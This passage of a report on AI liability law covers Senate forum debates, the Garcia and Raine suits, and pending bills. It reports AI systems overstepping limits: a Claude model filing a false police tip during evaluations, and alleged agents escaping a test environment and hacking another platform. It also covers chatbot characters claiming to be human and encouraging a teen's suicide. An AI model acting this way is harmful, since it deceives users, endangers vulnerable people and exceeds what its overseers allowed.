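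Castro wanted to focus liability on the operator, his term for the company that runs the chatbot. The same model may be used in customer service tools and health applications, and its developer can't easily foresee the risks of each one. The operator knows who its users are. Castro wanted regulators to consider whether the operator took reasonable steps against foreseeable risks, and to punish negligence more severely than honest mistakes. Surman objected to regulating only the operator, because it can do little about some of the flaws already in the model.

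Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and chief scientific officer of the healthcare company Abridge, instead based liability on whether a doctor makes the decision. Lipton (2023), in *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation*, wrote in a personal capacity that if a chatbot diagnoses and treats a patient with no doctor involved, all liability must rest with those who develop and deploy it. If a doctor reads its suggestions and makes the decision, he saw little difference from a doctor using Google. Surman's chatbot speaks directly to the user, so Lipton's approach would hold the lab and the company liable between them, but it does not specify each one's share. The comparison with Google is also rather generous to developers, since a busy doctor may check a ready-made diagnosis less carefully than a page of search results.

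The rule for collecting damages can matter more to the user than the exact shares of blame. Suppose she loses $100,000 and a court finds the lab 70 percent responsible and the company 30 percent, but the company has only $20,000. Under joint and several liability, which Arnold proposed, she can collect the full $100,000 from the lab, and the lab can then try to recover the company's share.

| Rule | Lab ends up paying | Company ends up paying | User receives |
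|---|---|---|---|
| Only the operator is liable | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Each pays only its own share | $70,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The lab can fairly complain that it pays an extra $10,000 because its customer ran out of money. Arnold defended the rule by arguing that victims know little about who was at fault, while large companies can negotiate their shares among themselves.

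A lab whose model is in high demand might still shift the cost back by requiring its customers to cover its legal liabilities, which is why Arnold wanted limits on such contract terms. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, took no position on liability, but his account of the market helps explain why a small company might sign such a contract. In *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman*, Sitaraman (2023) described hardware and cloud computing as highly concentrated, with a few large firms extending their control into models and applications. He suggested regulating parts of the industry like utilities, with equal terms for all customers and perhaps licences. Surman feared that a restrictive licensing regime would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers.

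Lewis expected the split of liability between developer and deployer to depend on the facts of each case. He asked Congress to give judges guidelines for deciding it, which Huddleston's questions do not include.

### Privacy law and the data AI needs

Schumer told reporters that the whole panel wanted comprehensive national privacy rules, but the panelists could not point to a single bill that would provide them, the Washington Examiner reported. Lewis and Surman both supported the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which had cleared a House committee in 2022. Its central principle is data minimization, which means that a company should collect and use only the personal data it needs for its product or service.

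The participants disagreed most clearly over state law. Castro, Shapiro and Ingis wanted a federal privacy law that would override the states' laws, and the trial lawyers wanted those laws left in place. Shapiro warned that the lack of a federal law would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, a figure from Castro's organisation. Castro also opposed a privacy law specific to AI. He counted nearly 1,800 American data breaches in 2022 and thought Congress should address all breaches, whether or not AI was involved. Jain preferred a general law too, but if Congress could not pass one, he wanted privacy protections in any AI bill.

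Huddleston addressed privacy in June 2024, seven months after the forums, in a statement to the House AI Task Force. She supported a federal privacy law that would override the growing number of state laws, 18 by then, but wanted it to target clearly defined harms and malicious conduct. She doubted that data minimization suited AI, because larger and more varied datasets can reduce bias and make medical models more accurate. She noted that Meta, Google and ChatGPT had faced delays in Europe over issues such as consent and the deletion of data from trained models. These cases show that such rules can keep products from users for a time, though they do not show whether Europeans were better or worse protected in the meantime.

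Jain had already dealt with part of this objection. He agreed that training data must be representative, and warned that using data only from people who opted in could skew it. He therefore wanted developers to leave out particularly sensitive data, remove names and identity numbers, and test whether a model reveals information from its training data. His example was a model that recommends HIV treatments. An attacker who can work out that someone's record was in the training data has probably learned that person's HIV status, and a court cannot undo that disclosure.

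Huddleston did allow for intervention before harm occurs if the harm is extremely likely, particularly if it is irreversible, so she might accept a rule against that risk. The remaining disagreement is largely over the burden of proof, because data minimization requires a company to justify collecting data, while Huddleston's approach requires the government to identify a harm before restricting collection. The civil rights groups were still dissatisfied with Congress in August 2026, when The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) called a Senate committee's work on several technology bills a missed opportunity.

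## How courts and Congress have treated AI liability since 2023

The Senate AI roadmap of May 2024 devoted one paragraph to liability. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that fast-moving technology and the "varying degrees of autonomy" of AI products make it hard to assign liability to companies and their users. The four senators asked committees to consider whether developers, deployers and end users needed additional standards or just clearer existing ones, and how to enforce them, but did not answer these questions themselves. The paragraph did not mention the disputes that had occupied the liability forum, such as Section 230 and how a developer and a deployer should share the cost of a harm.

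Another passage in the roadmap is closer to Huddleston's second question. The senators wrote that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws need to apply to AI "consistently and effectively", and encouraged committees to consider identifying gaps in their own areas and drafting language to fill them. They also wanted regulators to have access to the information they need to enforce existing law, because a company that can't explain its system may be unable to show that the system complies with the law.

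### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The main test of existing law so far has been a lawsuit that Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. When the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. The account in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) is therefore her version, which no jury ever tested.

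Users of the app chat with "Characters", many modelled on celebrities or fictional people. Sewell began using it in April 2023. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and also to one presented as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and quit the basketball team, and a real therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 Sewell found the phone his parents had confiscated and messaged a character he loved, saying he could come home to her right now. The character encouraged him, and he took his own life moments later.

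This is a hard case for Huddleston's view that harm often comes from a bad actor, because Garcia blamed the companies for the app's design, not another user for setting out to hurt her son. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and it gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Many characters insisted they were real people when asked.

Character Technologies replied that its app was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Florida's strict liability rule does not define a product, and its examples are things like a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, but a Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by someone hit by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway took a similar approach, holding that Character.AI was a product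 where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the missing age check, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it, such as a character's opinions.

Judge Conway dismissed only one of the claims:

| Claim | What the defendants argued | Ruling in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The app is a service | Proceeds, for design defects only |
| Negligence | They had no duty to prevent a suicide | Proceeds, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk they could control |
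| Negligence per se (breaking a safety statute, here one against sexual exploitation of children online) | The complaint describes no simulated sexual activity | Proceeds, because neither side properly argued the point |
| Failure to warn | Nothing suggests Garcia would have acted on a warning | Proceeds, because she says she would have stopped him using the app |
| Deceptive trade practices | The alleged deception did not harm Sewell | Proceeds, because Garcia alleges he believed the characters were real |
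| Unjust enrichment | Sewell got premium features for his money | Proceeds, because the features may not have been a fair return for his data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous or aimed at Garcia | Dismissed |

The wrongful death claim also survived. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and the judge let them raise the argument again after Garcia had gathered evidence on it.

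The ruling on Google matters more for the question of who pays. Garcia alleged that the model underlying Character.AI was first built at Google, and that Google then supplied computing power the product could not have existed without. The judge held that this could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. She also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, because its own researchers had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. This is close to Surman's example at the liability forum, with Google in place of the lab. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, feared that the decision might make any company that supplies a model for someone else's product strictly liable for whatever harm results, so developers might stop letting others build on their models. That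 probably overstates the ruling's reach, since Garcia alleged much closer involvement than an ordinary supplier has, but the order gives little guidance on how much involvement is enough for liability.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. They relied on users' right to receive the chatbot's words, and the judge agreed that they could assert it on users' behalf. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The Supreme Court has protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and she thought the defendants had not explained how a chatbot resembled them. She also drew on a separate opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when an AI model decides what content to remove from a website.

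Goldman called the suggestion that the output might not be speech "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", because words strung together are speech. He wrote that a court could reasonably ask who was speaking, but not whether there was speech at all. The free speech group FIRE also criticised the analysis as cursory in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. They have a point, since Barrett was writing only for herself and about the removal of posts. But even if a chatbot's answers are speech, the companies would not automatically win, because people can be liable for speech such as defamation and fraud.

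Goldman's objection to the product ruling is harder to answer. He argued that nobody can discuss defects in an app without discussing what it expresses, so the judge's distinction between the two fails. A missing age check is fairly easy to separate from the content of a conversation, but when a character insists it is human, the alleged defect is the words themselves. Goldman also thought the First Amendment ruled out compulsory age checks online. That argument has been somewhat weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to verify age, although the case did not concern chatbots.

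In January 2026, before Garcia had to prove that the design was defective and caused her son's death, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle her suit and several others, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Had the case continued, the judge could have returned to the speech question once both sides had presented their evidence. The court instead dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The May 2025 order remains useful to other plaintiffs as an example, but it does not bind other courts and it found nobody liable.

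### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked users seeking copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, it could be powerful evidence, because design cases often depend on whether the maker could have used a safer design. On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and directs users to emergency services.

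The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated *Raine* with eleven similar cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The lawyers' request for coordination covered eight of the twelve. Of those eight, five involve deaths but only two involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). An adult's case may be harder to win on some points, since a missing age check could not have harmed a 48-year-old man. In August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

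In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit over a murder-suicide in favour of a parallel one in state court. Courthouse News reported that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. His ruling let the federal case go ahead alongside the state one but did not decide the claims, which include defective design and failure to warn.

Huddleston's premise fits another case better, because it involves an obvious bad actor. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI argues that he alone should answer for the crime. But the suit also concerns OpenAI's own conduct. A court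 could find the gunman fully responsible and still ask whether a reasonable company would have built its product differently.

Juries have accepted claims about harmful design, though against social media companies. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old who said Meta and Google had harmed her with products designed to be addictive. The companies said they would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026). A chatbot developer could be in a weaker position than Meta because its own model writes the words, or in a stronger one if courts decide that those words are protected speech.

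State governments have also sued under consumer protection law. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had brought a similar suit in June. These cases avoid part of the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, because a state can challenge what the company told parents without proving that it is one. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

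### Can ordinary tort law cope?

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, can handle AI. The cases so far give this view some support. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) observes that the plaintiffs are mostly applying familiar doctrines to harmful conversations. The *Raine* complaint uses an old test under which a product is defective if it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway took her rule on duty from a 1992 Florida case about an electric company, and concluded without relying on an AI statute that a company that releases something risky may have to take precautions.

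The rulings so far offer limited guidance because judges have mostly been deciding whether claims may proceed. Settlements can compensate families, but they give later judges little to follow. *Garcia* also did not test the gaps that Arnold predicted in 2023, such as harm that nobody could foresee or that a criminal caused. In that case, the companies had allegedly been warned, and the person harmed was a customer.

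Goldman's complaint is nearly the opposite of Arnold's. He thinks courts are stretching existing law too far, and that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry" as a result. This is a problem for anyone who prefers existing law because it seems lighter than regulation. Product liability and consumer protection law are broad, and juries apply them after the event, so a company may find them harder to plan around than a narrow statute. Developers could therefore be worse off if the answer to Huddleston's second question is yes.

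### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune reported that month that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

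A bad actor is hard to find here. A person who files a false police report generally commits a crime only if he knows it is false, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic wanted the tip sent. The model can't be sued or prosecuted because it is not a legal person. A defender of Huddleston's view could say that people still caused the harm by giving a model access to live websites without adequate checks. That seems right, but it makes the developer responsible for carelessness, which the term "bad actor" doesn't describe well.

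A negligence suit over the real tip probably wouldn't win much, because the tip seems to have taken up little more than police staff time. If detectives had instead believed it and arrested an innocent man, who then lost his job, he would at least know whom to sue, since Anthropic was both developer and deployer. He would argue that a reasonable company would not let a model submit forms to the police unchecked. Anthropic could reply that nobody foresaw a false tip, or that the detectives broke the chain of causation by arresting him without checking it. The claim that nobody foresaw it gets weaker with every incident that developers report. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, but courts generally don't accept a later precaution as proof of earlier carelessness.

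His claim would be weaker under product liability. Florida and many other states let bystanders sue over defective products, so he would not need to be a customer. But strict liability normally applies to those who sell or distribute a product, and Anthropic was using its own model. A court might well decide there was no sale, which would leave him with a negligence claim.

Four advocacy groups are using existing law to seek not compensation but the kind of restriction that others are asking Congress to enact. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they invoke a state law on unfair business practices and ask a California court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to change their conduct. They cite the false tip and allege that agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and hacked another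 company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. No court has ruled on these allegations, and a general business statute may be a poor tool for supervising a whole industry.

Huddleston's published statements to Congress in 2023 and 2024 and her 2026 article on a federal AI framework do not settle whether a developer should pay when an agent acts against the developer's wishes. She accepts that some specific problems may need a response, and this could be one of them.

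### Two proposals in Congress

Garcia took her complaint about chatbot design to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) criticised, among other things, chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Later that month Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which has not become law. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal product liability claims when one harms them. That would settle the first dispute in *Garcia* before a case began, although a plaintiff would still have to prove that a defect caused the harm. The bill would help the man in the Philadelphia example less, because classifying a model as a product does not by itself settle whether the law covers a developer's internal use of it.

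The draft SAFE AI Act is closer to his case. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). He was a third party and the action was unintended, so he would not need to argue about sales. He would still have to show a loss, and much would depend on whether the final wording also required him to prove carelessness. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which might catch such behaviour before it harmed anyone. As of 4 December 2026, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. It would not override stronger state laws.

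Under any of these rules, a victim can collect only what the company or its insurer can pay. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite.
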